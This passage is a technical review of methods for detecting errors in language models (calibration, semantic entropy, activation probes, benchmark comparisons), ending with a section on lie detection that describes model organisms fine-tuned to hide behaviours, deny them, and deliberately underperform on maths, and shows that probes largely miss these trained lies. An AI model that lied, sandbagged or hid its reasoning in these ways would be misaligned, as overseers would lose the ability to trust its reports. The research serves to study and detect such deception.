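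They also tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. The model was badly calibrated because this training concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward. Dividing all the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. For example, if the logits are 2 and 0, this lowers the higher probability from 0.88 to 0.69.

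OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 was poorly calibrated after this kind of training, as Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) note in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was still far better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

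Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the study of calibration from lettered options to free answers. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests on trivia and maths, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Small models did about as well as large ones. Many chat models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

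Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from how base models learn. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning when that meaning is right only 60% of the time. In a simplified case with two possible meanings, lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the average prediction loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should make this correction if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved one step of this argument and have weaker support for the others. They also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers. The models for which this was easiest were also the best calibrated, which fits their explanation.

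Training on preferences removes the incentive to match probabilities to frequencies. In a family of models based on Mistral 7B, the version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made its calibration much worse.

Step-by-step reasoning also broke calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. If 60% of a model's samples reach the right answer on every question, its most common answer is always right, so it has 60% confidence and 100% accuracy. Base models were underconfident in this way on school maths problems. Current chatbots have usually had preference training and often reason before answering, so someone building a detector for one can't assume that its raw confidence is calibrated.

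### Self-assessment

P(True) works better when the model can compare its answer with alternatives. Kadavath and colleagues found that most scores were near 50% when the prompt contained no examples. They got better results on short answers when the prompt first listed five answers sampled from the model. For a question about the third US president, the prompt might list Monroe, Jefferson twice, Adams and Washington, then ask whether Monroe is correct. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC.

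They also trained models to predict whether they would answer correctly before they had given an answer. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". The training labels came from 30 sampled answers per question. The table shows the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model:

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
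| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration transferred less well than ranking. The model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well, but its Brier score on them was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on arithmetic too.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, made similar predictions with a difference-of-means probe at the end of the question. They trained it on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A classifier that saw only the question's text did slightly better than the probe on TriviaQA. But the probe beat both this classifier and the model's stated confidence by 10 to 22 points on people's birth years and by 5 to 18 points on the locations of cities. No method worked well on school maths problems.

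In models that sometimes answered "I don't know", those replies correlated strongly with the probe's score. The probe may therefore measure something like confidence, which would explain why it transferred between factual topics.

Yax and colleagues, whose models learned to predict accuracy only on questions like their training data, could measure both accuracy and confidence exactly because the questions were multiple-choice. Accuracy is the probability the model gives the right option, and output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are:

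consistency = 1 − H / log M

*H* is the entropy over the *M* options. If a model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01.

Before training, the ten models stated their confidence as written percentages, which were almost unrelated to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. Yax and colleagues then added a probe and a small set of trainable weights to each model, and trained both to predict accuracy. On topics left out of training, the correlation rose to 0.73. They didn't test the two additions separately, so part of this gain could come from using a probe instead of written percentages.

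That average combines different patterns for medical questions and arithmetic. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on other medical specialties, its predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was highly confident about many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score for guessing, although its real accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

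The arithmetic test was closer to its training data than the medical test was. Its difficulty level fell between levels in the training set, while the medical test covered new specialties. Across about 38,600 test questions, the shift from accuracy to consistency was gradual.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn its success rate on familiar topics much as an outside observer would, from how often it gets them right, but that on unfamiliar topics it can rely only on the strength of its own preference. This preference is not just a copy of the output probabilities. When the probe was placed in the middle of the network, its predictions still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. The models were small and answered without reasoning, so the results may not extend to current chatbots.

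Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, are more optimistic about transfer. They used reinforcement learning to teach models to decide whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger model. The models wrote a short rationale before each decision, and the skill carried over to the other subjects and datasets they tested. This is consistent with Yax and colleagues, because a model that learned to judge its own consistency would also make many good decisions on new topics.

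The gain over simpler measures was small. For Qwen3-4B on maths, the trained decisions had a macro F1 score of 0.80, which averages how well the model identifies the questions it can solve and those it can't. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, and agreement between five answers scored 0.78. Unlike these measures, self-assessment works before the model spends time on an answer. But the training needs care, because models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned to output only the decision kept on average 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science.

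A record of a model's past answers can predict its accuracy better than the model itself can. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked 26 open models that process images to predict their accuracy in different categories. Their predictions were off by 22 points on average. After the models received 15 of their past answers per category, marked right or wrong, the average error fell to 12 points. Using the accuracy in those 15 answers as the prediction gave an error of 9 points.

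### Errors that vary between samples

Semantic entropy has the best evidence in its favour of these four measures. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on six chat models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and maths. The average AUROC for predicting wrong answers was:

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers and solved examples | 0.698 |
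| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final activation | 0.687 |

Comparing semantic entropy with ungrouped entropy shows the value of grouping, because the two measures differ in how they treat wording. Semantic entropy also needs no labelled examples, and its scores were stable across model families and sizes. The probe did worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset.

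Grouping can also go wrong. One model answered a question about the launch of a British television service with "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer.

For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. They generated questions that each claim might answer, had GPT-4 answer every question three more times, and measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. P(True) was slightly better only when the most doubtful fifth of the claims were removed.

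They limit their claim to confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug named the right variant of a protein in some samples and the wrong one in others. The method is not meant to catch misconceptions from the training data, deliberate lies or systematic errors in reasoning.

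Farquhar and colleagues also argue that confabulations must be a major source of error, because semantic entropy beat a probe that could in principle detect other errors too. This is weak evidence, because the probe used only the final layer and was trained on 400 examples. A better probe might have matched semantic entropy.

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so in 2024 Kossen and colleagues proposed training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single run. The training labels come from sampled answers, so nobody has to mark answers as true or false. But even a perfect probe would give a score of 0 when all ten answers are the same wrong answer, because their semantic entropy is 0.

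### Confident errors

Some confident errors are misconceptions that the model learned in training. Simhi and colleagues looked for a more surprising kind, in which the model can answer the question correctly but confidently gives a wrong answer when the prompt changes. They worked with versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma:

1. They selected questions that the model answered correctly every time, once with its most likely answer and five times with random sampling.
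2. They asked each question again in a different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project.
3. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong.
4. They counted how many of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors had certainty above the threshold. The result was similar for all three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

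These rates alone don't show that confident errors are a distinct kind of error. Even if the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 would miss 28% of errors at its best threshold. Stronger evidence is that the same confident errors tended to recur in different settings. With Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the confident errors found in either of two settings appeared in both, compared with 5% for equally large random sets of errors.

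Chat training made the problem of confident errors worse. In the base version of Mistral, about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5. In the chat version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Raising the threshold to catch more of these errors would also flag more correct answers.

The first study used only two settings, one with deliberate spelling mistakes. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 prompts that were more natural and found that between 9% and 43% of such errors were confident. For the base version of Mistral on real Google queries, 40% were confident when measured by token probability and 20% when measured by semantic entropy. For the chat version, semantic entropy did slightly worse than token probability, at 31% against 29%. A probe trained specifically on confident errors improved on general methods by only 1% to 5%.

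All these percentages leave out questions that the model couldn't answer in the first place, so they don't measure how often misconceptions are confident.

### Guessing and declining to answer

A model can have useful internal confidence and still guess when it is unsure. In October and November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported how often leading models guessed on factual questions they could not answer correctly. The rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

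These figures measure abstention, which depends on the confidence threshold for answering. Two models with identical probabilities could have very different rates if one answers whenever the probability of its best option exceeds 10% and the other only when it exceeds 90%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point, the same 10% guess averages −0.8 points. They recommend changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers.

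To measure internal confidence instead, a tester can require an answer to every question and calculate the AUROC of the confidence scores.

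## Comparing the signals on the same outputs

Ranking the signals requires running them on the same outputs. A probe that scores 0.91 in one paper may be no better than a confidence measure that scores 0.79 in another, because the two papers probably used different models, questions and labels.

### Twenty-two detectors on six datasets

In *PARALLAX*, published in May 2026, Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B. They also ran four of the detectors on two of the datasets with eleven other models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

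Four of the datasets supply both correct and false answers. For these, a text-only control measured how similar the false answers were to the correct ones, using weighted word counts. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Any detector that scored within 0.05 of the control was flagged, because it might only be picking up differences in wording.

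The table shows one or two detectors for each signal, with DoLa standing in for the logit lens:

| Signal | Detector | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Differences between layers | DoLa | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| NLI | SelfCheckGPT | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Confidence | Mean log-probability | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
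| Confidence | P(True) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| None | Text-only control | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

The probe here was a logistic regression on one token's activation, simpler than Azaria and Mitchell's network. It beat SelfCheckGPT on both TruthfulQA and HaluBench in all twelve models. It averaged 0.71 on TruthfulQA and 0.88 on HaluBench, while SelfCheckGPT averaged close to chance on both. On RAGTruth, no detector in the table did much better than chance.

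Hussain and Kantarcioglu also built their own probe, DRIFT, which uses the differences between activations at four layers. It did about as well as Azaria and Mitchell's probe on HaluBench and slightly worse on TruthfulQA. Taking the differences didn't help, since a version without this step did at least as well on average.

They then trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on the other five. Of the 30 scores, 21 were between 0.45 and 0.55, and only two were above 0.6. Probes trained on medical questions, legal questions or RAGTruth ranked the HaluBench answers backwards, with scores of 0.31 to 0.35. Very little of what the probes learned carried over to other datasets. Some had learned little to begin with, since in the same experiment DRIFT scored only 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on RAGTruth after training on those datasets.

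### Discrepancies in PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their main table lists 0.39 for one detector and 0.78 for another, a probe that measures how much the activations vary over ten sampled answers. If the 0.78 is right, they are wrong to call RAGTruth unsolved. The same probe scored 0.82 on HaluBench but 0.27 on TruthfulQA. They suggest that on TruthfulQA the model repeats popular misconceptions with little variation.

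The paper gives two scores for the text-only control on HaluBench, 0.77 in the table and about 0.50 in a figure. The 0.77 is probably correct, because it matches DRIFT's reported lead over the control. If so, the best probes beat the control by 0.14 rather than 0.41. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT led by only 0.04, which the paper's own rule would flag, but the paper counts this lead as evidence of a real internal signal. DRIFT's score on HaluEval is 0.96, 0.91 or 0.64, depending on the table.

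The control is also flawed because it uses the correct answer, which a detector in real use doesn't have. Its score of 0.98 on HaluEval shows that the false answers are worded differently from the correct ones, but not that a detector could tell from the wording which is which. Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, so it evidently did not exploit the difference. A classifier trained on the words of the answers would have been a better control.

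It is also doubtful that the tested models wrote the answers in RAGTruth and HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe as freely generated. They report a single count of false answers for each dataset, 153 of 500 for RAGTruth and 250 of 500 for HaluBench. If twelve models had each written their own answers, the counts would have varied between models. RAGTruth's human labels also came out months before Meta released Llama 3.3. Most likely, Llama 3.3 read answers that other models had written. The scores would then measure how well its activations and probabilities reveal other models' mistakes, and a score of 0.46 would be weak evidence about how well they reveal its own.

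### When the tested models write the answers

*OpenHalDet*, published a month later, avoids this uncertainty. Its four main models, from the Llama and Qwen families, generated their own answers to questions from 17 datasets, and GPT-4o mini labelled them. All 16 detectors then scored the same answers. None of them used the logit lens. The table shows AUROC for two of the models, with the question-answering columns averaged over up to eight datasets:

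| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, questions | Qwen3-8B, questions | Llama 3.1 8B, RAGTruth | Qwen3-8B, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| P(True) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

The probe had the highest score in every column, but its lead over the best output-based detector was only 4 or 5 points. Perplexity is a strong competitor because it requires no training, extra answers or access to activations.

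On RAGTruth, the probe scored between 0.70 and 0.78 across the four models, far above its 0.46 in *PARALLAX*. A second detector, MIND, which trains on activations without human labels, reached 0.84 with Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.51 in *PARALLAX*. Several things differ between the two studies besides who wrote the answers:

- People labelled the RAGTruth answers in *PARALLAX*, while GPT-4o mini labelled those in *OpenHalDet*.
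- *OpenHalDet* averages the activations over the whole answer by default, while the probe in *PARALLAX* read only the last token.
- *OpenHalDet* gives one score for all of RAGTruth, so part of it may come from telling the dataset's tasks apart. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list only news and question answering as the domain of their RAGTruth sample, which may have left less room for this shortcut.

Semantic entropy did much worse here than the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that *OpenHalDet* sampled five answers instead of ten. On RAGTruth, the length of the answers is probably another reason. Two long answers rarely entail each other completely, so the method may put almost every answer in its own group and give most questions the same high entropy.

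The ranking also changed with the task. The probe did best at checking whether a model had called software tools correctly, where it scored 0.86 to 0.93. It scored only 0.57 to 0.67 on summaries. On multiple-choice questions in several languages, Llama 3.2 3B's perplexity scored 0.79 and the probe 0.68.

One of the benchmark's conclusions is that more access to a model does not guarantee better detection. For Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that use token probabilities averaged 0.665 and those that use activations averaged 0.659. But the activation detectors include both contrast-consistent search, at 0.57, and MIND, at 0.75. An average over detectors reflects the researchers' choice of detectors more than what the activations contain.

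*OpenHalDet* trains and tests each probe on the same dataset and has no baseline that uses only the question. Its scores therefore don't rule out that the probes mostly detect hard questions.

### A near-perfect score on HaluEval

Also in June 2026, Aiersilan reported in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* that linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval. Methods based on sampling several answers scored no higher than 0.541 on any of four datasets.

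The design of the comparison gave the sampling methods an expected AUROC of 0.5, equivalent to chance, however well they measured uncertainty. The benchmark supplied one correct and one false answer to each question. The probes scored these answers, but the sampling methods did not use them and instead generated new answers from the question alone. Apart from random variation, they therefore gave the correct and the false answer to a question the same score. Aiersilan acknowledges this limitation and expects sampling to do better when models write their own answers.

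The probe scores should also be treated with caution because there was no text-only control, each test set had only about 80 answers, and the reported layer was the one with the highest AUROC. Another result suggests that surface features helped. The spread of the last token's attention in the first layer, where the model has done almost no processing, scored 0.87 to 0.94 on HaluEval. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer, but the length of the answer, or words it shares with the passage, could produce the same pattern.

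The probes scored even higher, 0.998 to 1.000, on 400 simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. Those statements cover only 78 facts, so many facts must appear several times, and a random split would put the same facts in both the training and the test data.

For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a linear probe on the last token scored 0.91 in Aiersilan's study but 0.66 in *PARALLAX*, although both used versions of the model compressed to 4 bits. Choosing the best layer on the test data is unlikely to explain the 0.25 gap. The gap is larger than most differences between signals within either study, so a builder should rerun the strongest competitors on the same data instead of copying their scores from another paper.

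### What activations add to the output

Even a fair ranking doesn't show whether the activations contain information that the output lacks. To find out, a researcher can build the best possible detector from the output alone, then add the activations and measure the improvement.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, from October 2026, does this for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on cybersecurity questions. In one task, the models had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a number that did not exist. The other task was multiple choice. The output-based detector combined five sources of information:

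- the answer itself
- its length and format
- its full text (for multiple choice, the text of the chosen option)
- token probabilities and agreement between samples, plus stated confidence in the recall task
- the question

A separate logistic regression turned each source into a score, and another combined the five scores. The researchers then added a sixth score, from a probe on the activations at about 70% of the model's depth. The last column of the table follows from the AUROCs, since an AUROC of 0.80 means that the detector ranks 20% of the pairs of right and wrong answers incorrectly:

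| Model and task | Output only | Activations only | Both | Reduction in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 24% |

In the recall task, activations scored very well alone, but adding them raised AUROC by less than half a point. There was little room for improvement. For Qwen, a detector that saw only the catalogue numbers in the answer already scored 0.983, partly because the same invented numbers could appear in both training and test data. Measured by misranked pairs, the activations helped almost as much on this task as on Qwen's multiple-choice answers.

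The first output baseline included only the text of the option Llama chose, but Llama tended to explain its choice. When the researchers added the full response, the baseline rose from 0.747 to 0.769 and the gain from activations fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Some of the information the probe had seemed to find inside the model was therefore in the text the model had written.

A faulty baseline has the opposite effect, making a probe look better by comparison. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes such a bug in lm-polygraph, a maintained library of uncertainty measures. Its P(True) prompt offers the replies "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the models usually answer with a letter, but the library uses the probability of the word "True". For Qwen3-4B, the resulting AUROC was 0.42 on MMLU and 0.19 on TriviaQA, so on TriviaQA the score usually ranked wrong answers above correct ones. Comparing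 the probabilities of the letters A and B instead raised the average AUROC for three Qwen3 models by 0.13 on MMLU.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that, across 14 models, controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the signal in activation probes. The rest could not be recovered from the output, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training. A probe may therefore catch confident errors that no confidence score can in some models, but add almost nothing in others.

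Kazei's results for Qwen3-1.7B are an example of the second kind. The probe's small lead over the best prediction from the prompt was within the variation between test splits, and on questions about obscure facts the probe did 2.5 points worse than that prediction.

### Probes on other models' activations

If a probe reads information private to a model, it should predict that model's errors better than a probe on a different model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by training classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's activations on the same question. On standard tests, the model's own activations gave no advantage.

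This fits Seo and colleagues' finding that a small text encoder can predict many of a model's errors from the question alone, since another model's activations can represent a question's difficulty just as well.

But the standard test may not reveal private knowledge even if it exists. Ashuach and colleagues suspect the result arises because models often get the same questions right or wrong. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 900 of 1,000 questions. A probe that perfectly predicted the second model's errors would be 90% accurate for the first, and private knowledge could improve the predictions only on the other 100 questions. Testing on those questions alone would be more informative.

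Their probes also used only activations from the question. A probe on the answer has more information, since the model may process a wrong answer differently from a right one to the same question. Reading the answer with another model can also help, as Tan and colleagues found for errors that a model repeats every time.

### Hidden knowledge

A model has hidden knowledge if its activations separate right answers from wrong ones better than its output does. One way to measure this is to take many right and wrong answers to a question, pair each right answer with each wrong one, and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Two right answers and five wrong ones make ten pairs. If the output probabilities rank five pairs correctly and a score based on activations ranks seven correctly, the model's external knowledge of that question is 0.5 and its internal knowledge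 is 0.7, a relative gap of 40%.

Researchers found an average gap of the same size for three open models answering factual questions without documents. In some cases, the internal score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. The measure compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't score better by recognising hard questions. If the internal score was trained on labelled answers and the output score was not, that difference could still explain part of the gap.

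*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar advantage for activations in estimating numbers. A linear model trained on activations and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's own written answers, especially for less common statistics. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering.

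It isn't clear that such a language model represents the statistic itself. Its activations for a region might represent wealth and population, from which a linear model can estimate an unfamiliar figure such as the number of new businesses. The study's transfer results are compatible with this, because a linear model could beat the language model's written answers on a new statistic without labelled examples of it. The information in the activations is useful even if the language model never combines it into an estimate.

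In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Kevin Liu, Stephen Casper and colleagues found that when probes did better than a model's answers, it was often because the probes were better calibrated on uncertain questions, not because they were confidently right more often. Suppose a model's output gives a false statement a 60% probability of being true and a probe gives it 45%. The probe is correct and the output is wrong, but neither is confident. It would be a mistake to count this as a case where the model knows the truth and says something else.

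### A reversed conclusion

*Correctness Is a Direction*, by Armstrong and colleagues, concludes that models' activations contain more information about correctness than their outputs use. The group changed its conclusion in October 2026, and the paper's public record now has a rewritten abstract and a new title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

The earlier version compared a difference-of-means direction with the average log-probability of each answer's tokens. On four-option science questions with Qwen2.5-7B, selecting answers by the direction gave 80% accuracy, while selecting them by log-probability gave 48%. Another test used the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B and every option from 500 such questions. The direction separated right options from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability.

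Log-probability was a weak baseline because it scores each option separately, as if the model had written it after the question, and so favours common phrases over rare ones. The later version also shows the model all the options with letters and reads the probability of each letter, which is how people usually give such tests to language models. On knowledge tests, the best of these lettered scores outperformed the direction in all 36 comparisons, while the direction outperformed the original kind of baseline in 34 of them.

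The authors have therefore reversed their main conclusion, although most of the original measurements have held up. The stronger baseline appears to be the reason for the reversal. It has an advantage because the model sees all the options at once, whereas the direction scores one option at a time. The later result shows that the direction is unnecessary for multiple-choice tests, but it is weaker evidence about open questions, which have no options to show the model.

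The earlier version, which mainly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B and other small models, includes one test on open questions. A model generated five answers to each TriviaQA question, and the direction was used to choose one. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's most likely answer. A perfect choice among the five would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues blame the difference in format, since the direction came from short multiple-choice options and the generated answers were often full sentences.

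TruthfulQA remains the exception in both versions, where the direction does much better than the output for nearly every model. This may reflect hidden knowledge, because the questions are designed to make popular falsehoods seem likely. The direction may instead be detecting style, since it came from 50 TruthfulQA questions and the true answers in that dataset may share features such as cautious wording. The earlier version has no text-only control that could separate the two explanations.

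### Combining signals

If activations and outputs contain partly different information, a detector that uses both should outperform a detector that uses only one. The combined detector did better in all four comparisons in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. Liu, Casper and colleagues also improved accuracy by combining answers with probes, since each did better on some of the questions.

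Hussain and Kantarcioglu had less success combining four of their own detectors with a logistic regression. The combination scored below the best single detector on TruthfulQA (0.70 against 0.73) and RAGTruth (0.51 against 0.57). It also scored slightly below the best single detector on HaluBench (0.956 against 0.966), although they report an improvement there from 0.915.

All four of those detectors read activations from the same layers, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. On RAGTruth, two of them were close to chance, and the other two scored only 0.57. A logistic regression with few training examples can give the weakest detectors too much weight and add noise to the better ones. A combination is more likely to help when its detectors fail on different outputs, for example when one reads activations and another compares the answer with a document.

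The order in which a builder adds signals also affects how much compute they use. Token probabilities and answer length take almost no extra compute, and a probe needs labelled examples but no extra answers. In *PARALLAX*, SelfCheckGPT's extra answers took about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model. A builder who started with the signals that need the least compute, and kept each further one only if it improved the score on held-out data, would have noticed both the small gains in the recall task and the failed combination on RAGTruth.

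## Catching falsehoods the model does not believe

When a model lies, its computation should contain some information that the statement is false. The travel company's chatbot calls Sydney the capital of Australia because of its instructions, but answers Canberra in a neutral setting. A detector might find a trace of the right answer or of the conflict between the two answers. If the model had instead learned in training that Sydney is the capital, it might contain nothing that marks the answer as false. A lie should therefore be easier to detect than an honest mistake. This is hard to test, because a false output alone doesn't show that the model lied.

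### Proving what a model believes

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes several ways a model can appear to lie when it is not lying. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a reflexive response to the name, not a plan to mislead her. A model playing a dishonest character may just be following an instruction to write fiction. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so that an answer contradicting its usual one is sincere.

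Even careful labels of whether a model lied are unstable. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) labelled an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model had said in a neutral setting. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with more information about each case, about 25% of them changed.

Many tests use model organisms, which are models that researchers fine-tune to show a behaviour they want to study. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of model organisms with public weights. None came with strong enough evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. For some families, the creators had checked only the models' behaviour. The best evidence was for Gender Secret, a family in which each model treats every user as male, or every user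 as female, but denies knowing the user's gender. Even there, one model meant to treat users as female assumed they were male 23% of the time in new situations.

Another problem was that many of the organisms came from Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. Without any training in hidden behaviour, it falsely confessed on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions, including one that asked whether it had a hidden objective. On questions about four specific hidden behaviours, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

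Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each has one of seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English. The training had four steps:

1. They wrote a system prompt (standing instructions) that described the behaviour. It told the model to reason about the behaviour openly before answering, but to deny it in the answer itself.
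2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about 2,000 questions, some to elicit the behaviour and others to mark its limits.
3. The base model answered them with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections.
4. They removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the transcripts.

To check what the models believed, Cooney and colleagues discarded any answer whose chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But the models had been trained on such reasoning and might only be reproducing it, so they added new tasks that depended on the belief without asking about it. For example, translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French requires choosing a masculine or feminine form. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 showed the intended behaviour in 60% of such cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The maths models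 reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

This is better evidence than earlier test models had, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method can already detect.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

The Institute's study compared four detectors:

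- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the model's chain of thought, but not the system prompt.
- The Apollo probe, named after the research group that designed it, trains on statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive. It averages its scores over the tokens of the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation where the model answers "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied.
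- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects after the answer, and uses the differences in log-probability between "yes" and "no".

To elicit prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues told models to give false answers to trivia questions that each model had answered correctly in a neutral setting. They tested 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Part of the judge's improvement probably comes from the chain of thought. The judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which write no separate reasoning, and at least 0.74 on every other model.

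The other three detectors did much worse on the models trained to lie. The table shows medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers, when verifying the beliefs, had removed answers whose reasoning did not reveal the hidden belief. A model that lied without saying so in its reasoning would be much harder for the judge to catch.

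With an AUROC of 0.75, the Apollo probe still ranked many lies above honest answers. But its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and at that threshold it caught hardly any of the lies. For instance, a detector that flags 1% of honest answers and 5% of lies has a balanced accuracy of (0.99 + 0.05)/2 = 0.52. A better threshold would raise balanced accuracy to some extent, but an AUROC of 0.75 is still far too low to support a confident claim about what a model believes.

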